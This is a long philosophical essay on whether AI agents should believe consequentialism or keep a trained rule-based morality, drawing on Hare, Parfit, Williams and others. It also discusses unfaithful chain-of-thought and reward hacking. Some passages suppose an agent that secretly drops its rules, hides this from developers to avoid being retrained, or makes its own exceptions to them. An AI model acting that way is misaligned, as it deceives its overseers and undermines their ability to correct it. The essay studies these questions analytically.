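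Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, imagined an archangel with superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human failings. In a new situation he sees at once the consequences of everything he could do, and he picks a course that he could accept whichever of the people affected he turned out to be. He needs no moral rules or intuitions. The prole, named after the lower class in Orwell's *1984*, is the opposite extreme. He cannot think critically about morality even when he has time, so he has to take his principles from other people. Hare thought that everyone resembles both to some degree, and that people should think like archangels only as far as they have an archangel's powers. Those who overrate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels".

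An agent could have the archangel's knowledge and powers of thought and still have failings, and this matters most when the failing is bias. Parfit observed that if we want someone to be dead, we easily come to believe, falsely, that their death would make the outcome better. He concluded that people should be strongly disposed not to kill unless they think that killing would do very much more good. Hare gives the milder example of a man who persuades himself that a lie would get him out of trouble with little harm to anyone else.

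Intelligence alone does not fix this, because a clever agent that wants a certain conclusion can find better arguments for it. An agent that wanted only the best outcome would be safe, but it would have to know this about itself. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour poorly, and tended to describe harmful behaviour as less common when the question was about themselves.

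Calculating consequences also takes time and often goes wrong. Railton points out that some emergencies require people to act before they could finish deliberating, and that choosing which shoelace to tie first is not worth any deliberation. Someone who insisted on calculating how long to deliberate would first have to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. A faster and better informed agent has fewer of these problems. Even for people, they are only a reason to rely on habits and rules, which a person can do while believing C, just as a driver can brake without thinking and still know why she learned to.

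Some benefits disappear when people aim at them. Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan called these "calculatively elusive". Railton's examples include a self-conscious man who becomes awkward at parties because he keeps wondering how to act, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentrating. An agent with complete control over its attention could reflect on that value without falling.

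Greater ability does not help in the same way with friendship, because a friend who is willing to leave whenever she could do more good elsewhere would be just as willing if she were brilliant. Parfit thought most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. He expected "pure do-gooders", people who are always disposed to do whatever makes the outcome best, to act on these desires only rarely. Whether an AI would lose anything by being a pure do-gooder depends on whether it has friendships and projects of its own, though people attached to it might lose something either way.

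The more capable an agent is, the more people may need to trust it. People rely on a promise because they expect the other person to keep it even when breaking it would do slightly more good, so they have less reason to rely on an agent they know believes C. If the agent is much cleverer than they are, they also cannot check its calculations. But if they could verify that it always keeps its promises, they would have little reason to mind what it believes about why promises matter.

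This is difficult to verify in a clever agent, which could pretend. Hare notes that lying changes the electrical properties of his skin, as it does in most people who have had a decent upbringing, and says he is glad of it. Others might more easily trust an agent that gives no such signs if it did not believe C at all.

Parfit considered one further ground, that C sometimes implies a person has acted wrongly but is not bad and should feel no remorse. People who believed this might stop caring much about acting wrongly, but Parfit doubted that they would. An example of Hare's supports him. Hare imagines hiding a young woman in his luggage to get her out of East Berlin. He is quite sure he ought to lie to the border guards, but he feels guilty as he does it and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. His moral feelings do not depend on his considered view of what he ought to do.

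The worry may be more serious for language models, because models that learned to cheat on faulty tests often began to behave worse in other ways too, unless their instructions had called the cheating acceptable. A model that believed C but mostly followed M would regularly do things it classed as wrong, so its behavior might also get worse in general.

### One agent or many copies

Much of the case for disbelieving C is about what would happen if everyone believed it. Venkatesh argues that this does not settle what any one person should believe. He uses an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which several adults are standing around a frozen pond when a child falls through the ice in the middle. The ice is so thin that if two adults go out, everyone will fall in. If you know that no one else will go, you ought to go, even though it would be disastrous if everyone did.

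Accepting C might be harmful only if many people do it. If everyone else stays the same, one person who accepts C does little damage to trust, because most people never rely on her promises or know her moral views. Venkatesh imagines that she goes into politics, breaks promises whenever this advances her career, and uses her power to relieve poverty. C could then imply that she should accept C, even if this makes close friendships impossible for her. Parfit had made a similar point in January 1983. He expected most people to keep the motives they had, and concluded that C might imply that he should become a pure do-gooder. Few others are likely to do the same, since people seldom give up their friends and projects for the general good.

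The answer can be different for a group. In a case that Venkatesh adapts from B. C. Postow, Mary and her partner have a neglected garden. It would be best if one of them watered while the other weeded, because if both watered, they would drown the plants. But watering is more urgent, so if either of them does nothing, the other ought to water. Both are tired, and each expects the other to do nothing. Each therefore ought to water, although in a clear sense the couple ought not to both water. In the same way, C might imply that each person ought to accept C, given what others will do, but that the group ought not to.

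Some philosophers think a group accepts a theory when most of its members do. Others think it must teach the theory to children, defend it in public and rebuke people who reject it. Venkatesh argues that C is probably self-effacing for groups on either account, if universal belief in C would do harm. He admits that this result is odd, because groups would have to discourage their members from accepting a morality that is true and that each member ought to accept.

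Many copies of one model are usually more like the couple than like the lone rescuer, who can assume that the other adults will stay where they are. Copies with the same training tend to respond to the same argument in the same way, so a copy that finds Sidgwick convincing should expect other copies that read him to be convinced too. If all the adults around the pond were copies of one person, and each set out because nobody else was moving, they would all go into the water. Venkatesh's point about trust also fails for a popular model, because many people rely on it and can read about how it behaves.

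A single copy could still be in the rescuer's position. If it comes to believe C during one conversation, keeps no memory of the conversation and passes nothing on, its belief has no effect on the other copies. Decision theorists disagree about whether the copy should still consider that similar copies are probably reaching the same conclusion.

Developers do not have this problem, because one decision about training affects what all the copies believe. Parfit describes Collective Consequentialism, on which we ought to believe whatever moral theory would have the best results if we all believed it. For an ordinary person this can differ sharply from C, since other people will not all adopt that theory. The copies will, so a developer who considers only them gets much the same answer from both theories.

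This does not show that C is self-effacing for the copies. People could keep their friendships and ordinary morality while a million copies of a model believed C. The harm would come mainly from lost trust in the model, and developers would have to weigh that against whatever the copies did better because they believed C.

### Keeping M's rules knowingly

An agent that has found C can go on obeying M's rules because obeying them has good results. It would then be like Clare, who does wrong out of a love she ought to keep. Parfit tests her position with a harder case, in which Clare can save either her child or several strangers, and she saves her child. She accepts that this makes the outcome much worse, and that it might have been better if she had never loved him. But she had no reason to expect such a choice, and once she faced it she could not have stopped loving him in time to save the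 strangers.

Railton describes a similar case, in which Juan and Linda live in different cities and see each other every other week. One week Linda is depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows he would do more good by giving the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a village short of water. Railton thinks a consequentialist should say that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of person who could stay at home and donate the fare, he might also be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his whole life.

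Juan's trip could be wrong even if it comes from the best character he could have, as an example from Parfit shows. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in some obscene act. The criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, which the man will do to save his career. He ought to agree to the film, because it is the only way to save his children, but it will still be wrong of him to help with the crimes. An agent that knowingly keeps M's rules would therefore have to accept that it sometimes acts wrongly, for example when it refuses to carry out a theft that would do more good than harm.

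Whether the agent can go on like this depends on what sustains its behaviour. Clare's love for her child does not rest on a moral theory, so it survives her belief in C. An agent that refused to steal because it thought theft wrong in itself has lost its reason to refuse. But its training may have left it with an aversion to theft that sustains its behaviour as Clare's love sustains hers. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that a model's conduct can differ from its stated opinions, so the aversion might outlast the belief that theft is wrong in itself.

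If no aversion is left, the agent's only reason to follow the rule is C's argument for it. Hare compares moral rules to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 percent, it is rational always to wear one, because drivers cannot tell which kind of collision they will have. A driver who could tell would undo the belt in the 5 percent. An agent that could reliably recognise the rare useful theft would have the same reason to make an exception, and the better it became at predicting consequences, the more exceptions it would find.

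Clare's defence is also weaker for an agent that can change its own motives. Parfit imagines a love for one's children that would "switch off" whenever more lives were at stake. He thinks people who loved this way might produce better outcomes, but that human nature does not allow such fine adjustment. If a developer could give an agent this kind of motive, or the agent could give it to itself, then according to C the agent should have it rather than Clare's kind of love. Which motives an agent would keep once it could edit them is a further question.

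Keeping the rules knowingly may also fail to secure some of the goods that M was meant to protect. Railton answered the problem of friendship by saying that Juan acts out of love, and that his commitment to the good only sets limits in the background. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that this answer misplaces the problem, because the kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions that govern it, not just on their motives within it. If someone would end a friendship as soon as it stopped being for the best, that fact affects what the friendship is now. Promises are less vulnerable to this objection, because a person who relies on a promise mainly wants the other party to keep it. Williams objected instead that people could not keep the two ways of thinking apart.

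### Erasing C or dropping M

The agent could try to stop believing C. Under C, it should do this only if the belief does harm and the agent would stay ignorant of C for long enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model or retrain it, and an agent that believed C might have reason to ask them to.

The agent would find it awkward to carry out such a plan by itself. It would need to think C true to have a reason to continue, while aiming to think C false. If it half succeeded, it would lose its reason to finish. *Glaube nicht an mich!* ("Don't believe in me!") argues that, except in one special case, self-effacing theories involve incompatible intentions, practical dilemmas or pragmatic paradoxes, and that people should therefore give such theories up. Keefe (2021) defends theories that recommend their own erasure against three common objections,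 but develops two new objections and concludes that these trouble a radical form of sophisticated consequentialism more than they trouble a kind of virtue ethics.

In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart discusses a related problem and denies that self-defeat is enough reason to reject a theory. Even if Fullhart is right and C is true, the practical difficulty remains, but the agent could avoid it by leaving the work to its developers, who can believe C throughout.

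It is more doubtful that the erasure would last, because the same reasoner, living in the same world, could find C again. The pattern in M's rules would still be there if that was how it found C, and it could reread Parfit if it got the idea from him. To prevent this, somebody would have to work out how the agent found C and remove whatever led it there, and the agent might notice what they had removed. They would also have to deal with any notes the agent had left and any copies of itself it had told.

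An agent that drops M acts on C directly. This would be right for an archangel. But an agent that learns why its makers gave it M also learns that they believed C and expected it to do more good without C. They presumably knew something about its abilities and failings, so their choice is evidence that it would use C badly. The evidence is weaker if they were judging an earlier, less capable version, or if they were mainly worried about public opinion.

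C also requires the agent to consider how other people would react. If they learned that it now broke promises whenever it calculated that this would do more good, they might stop using it or retrain it, and it would soon be unable to do any good. The agent could conceal the change, as Venkatesh's politician does, but then it would be hiding C from people, who would probably trust it even less if they found out. If acting on C directly produced poor results, the agent would have reason, by C's own standard, to go back to following rules.

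### Revising M

The agent could also keep to rules but improve them. Hare thought that choosing rules was one of the main uses of critical thinking. In his view, the best rules are those that would lead people who accept them to act most nearly as an archangel would. To compare two rules, one has to weigh how good or bad their effects are in each kind of case against how often such cases occur. Hare complained that novelists such as D. H. Lawrence describe marriages that the traditional rule of fidelity makes miserable as if they were common, and persuade readers to reject the rule without asking how often such marriages occur.

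C will usually recommend some revision of M's rules, because M's designers are unlikely to have found the best possible rules at the first attempt. Finding C also gives the agent a reason to judge the rules by their effects, which it did not have while it believed M.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) raises a problem for this approach. It argues that consequentialists who choose a way of deciding by its effects can make all the same mistakes as those who choose acts by their effects. An agent that overestimates the benefits of a particular theft may also overestimate the benefits of a rule that permits such thefts. This problem is serious if the agent has a lasting bias, but less so if the mistakes come from haste or temptation, because an agent can choose its rules when it is under no pressure and has nothing to gain.

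A highly capable agent might also revise M until little of it was left. Hare thought that people need simple, general rules partly because they cannot learn very complicated ones. He also pointed out that if utilitarian rules can be as specific as one likes, following them amounts to judging each act by its consequences. An agent that could learn a rule with ten thousand exceptions might keep adding exceptions wherever they did good, and end up acting on C without deciding to drop M.

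Other people need to understand the agent, which limits this. A promise with ten thousand exceptions is of little use to the person who receives it. If many people rely on the agent, C gives it good reason to keep its rules simple, to follow them even in most cases where it thinks an exception would do slightly more good, and to be open about changing them. The agent could do all this while believing C, so this approach is more likely to last than one that depends on its ignorance. But it would have to convince people that it would keep to its rules.

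### How long hiding has to last

Anyone deciding whether to hide C from an agent has to consider how soon the agent might find it and what would happen then. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose hiding C produces a benefit b in every period in which the agent doesn't know about it. At the start of each period, the agent discovers C with probability h. Discovery ends the benefit and causes a loss L, which includes the damage to trust between the agent and the people who deceived it.

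The chance that the agent gets through the first period without discovering C is 1 − h, the chance that it gets through the first two is (1 − h)², and so on. The expected number of periods before discovery is the sum of these chances:

(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h

Since the agent discovers C sooner or later, hiding pays only if

b(1 − h)/h > L.

If b = 1 and L = 50, hiding has to last for more than 50 periods on average.

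| Who might discover C | h | Expected periods before discovery | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a low chance | 0.01 | 99 | Yes |
| One agent with a higher chance | 0.05 | 19 | No |
| 1,000 copies that share what they find, each with a chance of 0.0001 | about 0.095 | 9.5 | No |

A single copy with a 0.0001 chance of discovering C in each period would take 9,999 periods on average. If 1,000 copies share their findings, they all learn C once one of them discovers it, and the chance that at least one does so in a given period is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.095. With these numbers, hiding C is no longer worthwhile once there are more than 198 copies.

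The calculation assumes that the copies discover C independently. If they all read and thought exactly the same things, they would find C together or not at all, and a thousand copies would be no riskier than one. Copies of a real model talk to different people and work on different problems, so they fall between these two cases. The calculation also keeps h constant, but h would probably rise if the agent became more capable or if people published more about its training. If the agent went for many periods without finding C, this would be some evidence that h was low to begin with.

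The loss L depends heavily on what the agent does next. If it knowingly keeps following M's rules and forgives the deception, L might be only 5, and hiding would be worthwhile even with a thousand copies. If it secretly drops M, L could be far more than 50. People who erase C after a discovery start a new period of hiding and must add the loss from the erasure to L. If the erasure added another 50, hiding would have to last more than 100 periods to be worthwhile, and would fall just short even at h = 0.01. An early discovery also suggests that h was higher than they thought.

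### A reserve of believers

In the model, M goes on doing good as long as C stays hidden. But changes in the world or in technology could make M harmful, and people who had forgotten why they chose it would not take its bad effects as a sign that it was mistaken. Parfit feared that the long-term consequences might then be much worse than if people had gone on believing C.

M gives some weight to preventing disasters, as any plausible morality does. So if believers in M found out that believing it made nuclear war more likely, M might imply that they ought to stop believing it, just as it would if Satan threatened them. They would be less likely to respond to a smaller or more gradual loss, and would have no theory for working out what to believe instead.

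This is why Parfit wanted a few believers in C to keep the evidence. If M became disastrous, they would publish it. Others would learn that their moral beliefs came from self-deception and would lose confidence in them, which would prevent the disaster.

This plan is hard to combine with hiding C from a highly capable reasoner. Evidence good enough to change the agent's mind in an emergency would also change it at any other time. Each person who keeps the secret might also reveal it. Suppose that in each period the agent has a 0.01 chance of discovering C, and each of the ten people in the reserve has a 0.001 chance of revealing it. The combined chance is nearly 0.02, and the expected time before discovery falls from 99 periods to about 49. With b = 1 and L = 50, hiding C is then slightly worse than not hiding it, although the reserve might still be worth having for the disasters it could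 prevent.

The keepers could store the evidence on paper and never discuss it near a computer. But an agent that had read Parfit would know that people who hide C have a reason to keep such a reserve, so finding no trace of one would not reassure it much.

The keepers might not need to show an AI any evidence. Parfit's keepers had to persuade the public because they had no other way to change what people believed. Developers who believe C could retrain a model whenever M stopped doing good, and they would need only their own records of why they chose M. If the model could compare its earlier and later versions, it might still notice that its developers kept changing its morality in ways that improved results. It would then have the same kind of clue that Sidgwick found in the rules of common sense.

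The developers would also have to notice for themselves that M was doing harm. If the agent understands the world much better than they do, it is more likely to notice this early, but while it believes M, it has no reason to report minor harm as a fault in M. Making the agent a member of the reserve would solve this problem, but it would mean telling the agent about C.

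## Doublethink and rationalization

An agent that has found C may want to go on believing M, and its developers may want this too. It could believe C when it reflects on morality and M when it acts. This is doublethink, Orwell's word in *1984* for holding two conflicting beliefs. The agent could also look for arguments that M is true and accept whichever ones let it keep believing M. This is rationalization, because the agent has fixed its conclusion before weighing the arguments. An agent that followed M's rules only because they are useful would need neither doublethink nor rationalization, since it could follow them without believing M.

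### The theorist and the self

Sidgwick and Hare both thought that people do more good if they mostly do not think like utilitarians. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, asks who would then hold the utilitarian theory, and when. For Sidgwick, it was a class of theorists, who would understand why ordinary morality is useful while everyone else followed it. Hare thought each person could hold the theory in her calmer moments, when she can examine her habits.

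Williams thinks a person's two views of her own loyalty conflict. When she steps back, she sees it as a device that makes her act in ways that leave people better off. The rest of the time, she stands by a friend because he is her friend, and she thinks loyalty matters in itself. The utilitarian argument depends on her taking the second view, just as the king in Edward Craig's example needs subjects whose loyalty does not depend on his protection.

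Anna, who promised to lend Ben her van on Saturday, could run into this conflict. On Friday evening she reads some moral philosophy and concludes that promises matter only because people benefit from relying on them. On Saturday morning a neighbour asks for the van and seems to need it slightly more than Ben does. If Anna remembers Friday's conclusion, she will start to wonder whether this promise does enough good to be worth keeping, which a firm commitment to promises is supposed to prevent. Williams thinks she needs "some kind of willed forgetting" to keep the theory out of her mind when she acts, as class barriers kept it from ordinary people in Sidgwick's society.

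He calls the separation between oneself as theorist and the self one examines "an imposed and illusory dissociation". Anna's sense of which harms matter, and of which cases are alike, comes partly from the everyday dispositions she is examining. An agent that examined M would likewise rely on judgement that its training in M had shaped.

Smyth replies that nobody who reflects can avoid this strain. On his account, people step back from a disposition by imagining how they would justify it to someone who lacks it. A man who does this with his loyalty cannot just say that his friend deserves it, because the imagined person has no attachment to the friend. He has to point to something else that loyalty is good for. Smyth argues that Williams did the same when he later defended truthfulness by relating it to other things people value, such as science and freedom from tyranny. If the strain is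 inescapable, it is not a special fault in Hare's theory, and Hare may have described moral life accurately.

C creates a further problem for a believer in M. A loyal man who looks at loyalty from the outside finds an unfamiliar reason to value it, but he can accept that reason and still think that his friend deserves his support. C, however, implies that M's claim about theft is false. An agent that looks at M from C's point of view therefore finds both an unfamiliar justification for M and a denial of what it believes.

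### Thinking by rule and thinking critically

Hare expected objections of this kind. He compared the moral agent to a commander in battle, who can think about tactical details, the aim of victory and the general principles of warfare in the same stretch of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the comparison is plainly right about rules of thumb, which a commander follows only while they remain the best way to win. It is less clearly right about moral principles, because Hare wanted people to hold those much more firmly.

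Hare disliked the phrase "rules of thumb". Engineers and gunners use such rules to save time and thought, and they feel no compunction when they break one. Moral principles are different, as Hare's guilt about lying to the border guards shows. His most serious example comes from the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which the captain of a small warship must either drop depth charges among survivors in the water or let an enemy submarine escape to sink more ships. He drops the charges in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none.

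Hare answers Williams's best-known case in the same way. A man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting one, and Williams expects readers to feel that something is wrong with a theory that simply tells him to shoot. Hare agrees that any decent person would shoot only with the greatest repugnance. But a utilitarian can approve of the upbringing that produces this repugnance and still think the man ought to shoot.

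These examples show that someone can be convinced he ought to do something and also be horrified by it, even when he sees both clearly. This may be painful, but he need not contradict himself, because anguish is not another belief about what he ought to do. The captain, for instance, does not believe both that he ought to drop the charges and that he ought not to. Hare's defence therefore suits an agent that has kept the feelings that go with M but given up the belief in M. An agent with perfect recall could live like this too, because it would find no inconsistency when it compared its feelings with its theory.

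Williams was not satisfied, and wrote in a reply quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation", not just a mechanism for producing good results. He thought that someone who sees a promise as binding cannot at the same time see it as an archangel would, as a means to satisfying people's preferences. Hare's agent would avoid this difficulty if she could drop the critical theory whenever she took up the ordinary point of view, but she has learned both ways of thinking and has to keep one out of mind while she uses the other.

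She might manage this by using them at different times. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, explains Hare's idea by comparing her to a tennis player who reacts by instinct during a match and studies her strokes on video afterwards. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) considers the suggestion that the two halves of a contradiction could stay apart, each vivid only when the other is not, and adds that if this can work, it is "a sort of mystification". The contradiction would still exist even if she never considered both halves together.

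McDonough also doubts that the times would stay separate. In an example of Hare's, he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river, but an old friend arrives from Australia and wants to see the Oxford colleges that afternoon. Hare thinks critical thinking should settle such conflicts. McDonough argues that if a case this small requires critical thinking, people will need it constantly, and its results will keep conflicting with convictions their education made strong. He thinks this would leave them with two sets of moral standards and no way to choose between them.

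A capable agent would have even more trouble restricting critical thinking to set times. A tennis player cannot watch the video during a rally, but an agent that thinks quickly enough could examine the case for a promise between two sentences of a conversation. Hare reserved critical thinking for calm moments partly because people under stress lack the time for it. An agent with plenty of time would need some other reason to refrain from it.

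Akiba (2016), in *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?*, offers a way to avoid the contradiction. A utilitarian can raise either her friend's happiness by 5 units or a stranger's by 6. Utilitarianism ranks helping the stranger higher, but it may also recommend that she decide by a method that favours people close to her, and this method ranks helping her friend higher. She cannot believe both rankings, but Akiba points out that she does not have to, because people can reason from a proposition without believing it. A clerk who handles complaints may work on the assumption that the customer is always right, and people use the ideal gas law to make practical decisions while knowing that it is strictly false.

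This solution also passes the test of perfect recall, since an assumption can differ from a belief without contradicting it. The drawback is again that the agent no longer believes M. An agent that only assumes M may drop the assumption when a lot is at stake, just as the clerk will drop his when a customer demands a thousand pounds for a cracked teapot.

Akiba also explains why believing the original theory might get in the way even when little is at stake. The belief can distract someone who needs to concentrate on the situation, tempt her to abandon her usual way of deciding whenever the theory seems to recommend something else, or discourage her. Akiba imagines a person who believes she ought to repay every favour twice over but has settled for repaying what she can. When she thinks about the higher standard, her modest efforts may seem so pointless that she gives them up. An agent that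 believed C and lived by M could feel the same about giving away half its income if C required nearly all of it. These problems are reasons to expect that a self-effacing theory would recommend against continuing to believe it in the background, though Akiba does not regard them as reasons to reject such theories.

### Motives and reasons

Michael Stocker raised a related objection in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976). In his example, you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you for the second time. You thank him for coming all the way across town to cheer you up. He protests that he was only doing his duty, and you slowly realise that he means it. He came because he thought it would be best, perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not essentially because of you.

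Smith could avoid this by keeping his theory out of his mind and visiting you out of friendship. Stocker thought this would leave Smith with a divided self, because what moved Smith to act would no longer be what he thought justified the act. Stocker called this "moral schizophrenia" and believed a good life requires harmony between people's motives and reasons.

Many philosophers took this as an argument for virtue ethics, until Simon Keller argued that virtue ethics has the same problem. *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement* (Barry, 2016) retells his example. Arthur, Benjamin and Christine are staying in a hut when they see a family struggling to put up a tent in a storm, and each invites the family in. Arthur does it because the family are cold and wet, Benjamin because it would be generous, and Christine because a virtuous person would do it. On one standard account, an act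 is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Christine acts for that reason, yet Arthur seems the most virtuous of the three. Virtue ethics therefore also tells people not to be moved by its own account of what makes acts right.

Barry replies that nothing in this example forces anyone to hold inconsistent commitments. Benjamin wants to be generous, and being generous means caring directly about other people, so his aim leads him towards Arthur's motive. Woodcock (2021), in *Virtue Ethics Must be Self-Effacing to be Normatively Significant*, sides with Keller. Defenders of virtue ethics often say that a person with enough practical wisdom no longer needs to think about virtue, because she sees what a situation requires. Woodcock answers that consequentialists and Kantians can train their agents in the same way. He adds that only a perfectly wise person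 could do without reflection altogether. On her way to the hospital, she would have to know without reflecting that she should stop if she heard someone being assaulted, how long to stay at the hospital, and how often she could visit without breaking a promise to finish her work.

A highly capable agent might come closer to this ideal than people do, and so need to consult C less while acting, which would reduce the distraction but not the conflict. Keller's example shows that a gap between motive and justification is common and often harmless. If Arthur read the virtue ethicists' account of right action, he could accept it and go on caring about the family, because accepting it would not require him to deny that their being cold and wet matters. If an agent reads the case for C and accepts its claim that theft is not wrong in itself, it can keep its motive for not stealing, but it can keep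 M's explanation only by believing something it also denies.

### Moral belief outside the seminar room

Many moral error theorists face this conflict. According to error theory, claims such as "stealing is wrong" are false, because nothing has the kind of authority that such claims attribute to morality. These theorists also think moral belief is useful, so they have to decide what to do with a belief they consider both useful and false.

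In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson recommends keeping moral beliefs, a position called conservationism. An error theorist can believe in the seminar room that nothing is wrong, yet believe that kicking a dog is wrong when she sees someone do it in the street. Olson thinks this takes little effort, because moral beliefs come easily to people with ordinary emotions, and they seldom think about philosophical arguments.

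Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001) describes the same behaviour differently. Joyce thinks a person's real beliefs are the ones she would state in her most critical context, where she examines the assumptions she makes everywhere else. If she denies in the seminar room that anything is morally wrong, then she does not really believe that kicking a dog is wrong, even when she sincerely says so in the street. She is immersed in a kind of fiction. Joyce recommends that error theorists adopt this fiction knowingly, because he thinks it strengthens their resolve. For example, a man who wants to stay fit may tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups. He knows that missing a few would do no harm, but if he let himself think about that every day, he would soon miss most of them.

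Suppose an agent can recall everything it has thought in every context and compare it all at once. If it asks whether theft is wrong in itself, it will find that it answered yes hundreds of times while working and no on the one evening when it studied the question. It will also see that it weighed the arguments only that evening. By Joyce's standard, it believes C, and M has become a fiction. Olson's proposal could still work only if the agent did not ask the question, or if its answers while working did not depend on what it had concluded that evening.

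The second possibility is real, since a language model could calculate with a false law of gravity and still recognise the law as false when asked to criticise it. A model that keeps no memory between conversations also keeps its contexts separate by default. It can discuss Sidgwick with one person and treat a promise to another as sacred without noticing the difference. Developers who wanted to preserve M could keep the agent's memory short, but the agent could not then learn from one task to the next.

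Keeping contexts apart can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent has promised a client some warehouse space. When it reflects, it judges that using the space for something else would do slightly more good, so it pays a broker £10 to arrange its release from the promise. When it goes back to work, it regards the promise as binding and pays the broker £10 to restore it. A broker who knew the agent's timetable could repeat this every week. An agent that remembered both payments would see that it had spent £20 to end up where it started, and neither C nor M would justify the spending.

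### How a protected falsehood spreads

Rationalization would be more comfortable, because an agent that convinced itself of M would have no conflict left to manage. Williams gives the example of an employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman but will not admit it. He produces some other reason, which may even be relevant, but which he believes "solely because it suits the purpose". Williams regards this as a deep form of irrationality that involves self-deception.

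Hare also worried about rationalization when he compared moral rules. A rule that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it correctly. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it might do less good in a society with seducers skilled at rationalization, who would convince themselves that marriages were breaking up when they weren't.

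Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued in two 2008 essays that a false belief is hard to protect without further falsehoods. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* argues that facts have causes and effects, so each fact leaves traces in others. If you tell a geologist that a stone from your driveway came from a beach, you do not know which of its features will reveal the lie. To maintain it, you may have to tell more lies about the stone, the beach and geology. *Dark Side Epistemology* adds that anyone who keeps defending a falsehood will eventually conflict with the general rules of good reasoning, since those rules would expose it. They then need false rules as well, such as that everyone has a right to their own opinion and so nobody has to give reasons.

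An agent could get into this position while trying to reconcile M with C. Suppose it decides that the two never really conflict, because breaking a promise never does more good than keeping it. It refuses to revise this belief, whatever the evidence. The agent manages water pumps for some farms and has promised its only spare pump to Rosa, whose field is slightly damp. Then Idris reports that his field is flooding and he will lose his whole crop.

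The first thing the agent has to deny is a neighbouring fact. If Idris's field is flooding, breaking the promise would do more good, so the agent must believe that it is not flooding. But a water gauge on Idris's land gives a flood reading. Suppose the agent was 95 percent confident that the gauge works. A working gauge always detects a flood and gives a false alarm once in a hundred times when there is none. A broken one gives a flood reading half the time, at random. If the agent is certain that there is no flood, its confidence in the gauge after one reading is

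(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.0095 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.28.

The table compares it with an open-minded agent, which initially thought there was a 30 percent chance of a flood. It assumes that false alarms are independent of each other.

| | Before any reading | After one flood reading | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded agent: chance of a flood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Open-minded agent: confidence in the gauge | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
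| Agent that protects its belief: chance of a flood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that protects its belief: confidence in the gauge | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Both agents reason correctly from their starting beliefs. The second cannot revise its belief about the flood, so it has to revise its belief about the gauge, and after two readings it is almost certain that a working gauge is broken.

The agent also uses the gauge to decide when to open the sluices, so if it stops trusting the gauge, it will manage the water badly. To avoid this, it could adopt a special rule that gauge readings do not count as evidence when a promise is at stake, perhaps because nobody can really know the consequences of breaking a promise. But if nobody can know that, the agent cannot know that breaking promises damages trust, which was its main reason for thinking that keeping them does the most good.

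The rule also affects what the agent believes about itself. The agent can see from its records that it accepted the gauge's readings all year and rejected only the two that counted against its promise to Rosa. It can conclude that it is biased, which would expose the protected belief, or it can tell itself that it judged those readings fairly. If it tells itself this, it has a false belief about its own reliability and may check its other forecasts less carefully than it should.

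Accepting M does not require even the first of these steps. An agent could say, as a follower of Ross might, that sending the pump to Idris would do more good but would still be wrong, and it would then have no reason to doubt the gauge. Moral claims that stand on their own in this way are connected to fewer observable facts than claims about floods or stones. But an agent that understood the case for C and was determined to keep M would still have to protect some of its beliefs. It might have to underrate good arguments, hold C to a higher standard of proof than M, and believe that it had rejected C on the merits. If it knew why its trainers had taught it M, it might also have to believe that this made no difference.

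An obvious reply is that people hold false beliefs all their lives without letting them affect their other beliefs. A careful accountant may believe that her horoscope predicts her week and still keep accurate books. A scientist may be sure that his mediocre son is a genius. Facts may be entangled, but one false belief leads to another only if somebody draws the inference, and most people do not bother. The accountant never asks what else would have to be true if the planets affected her meetings, and she has little reason to ask as long as she does not base important decisions on her horoscope.

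This reply is convincing for people but weaker for a highly capable reasoner. It draws more inferences and notices more connections, so beliefs that stay separate in the accountant's mind might not stay separate in the agent's. M also concerns nearly everything the agent does, whereas a father's opinion of his son matters mainly at home. There is some evidence that language models don't keep falsehoods fully isolated either, since Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single false fact made it worse at telling real places from fictional ones. But this was a side effect of training, not a result of the model reasoning from one falsehood to the next.

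### Reasons after the fact in language models

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the reasoning leads to the answer or only justifies it afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both has made a mistake, and it may have settled on "yes" first and found reasons afterwards. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 13 percent of pairs, with an apparently sensible argument each time. It sometimes defended the two answers with different versions of the facts. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, was 0.04 percent.

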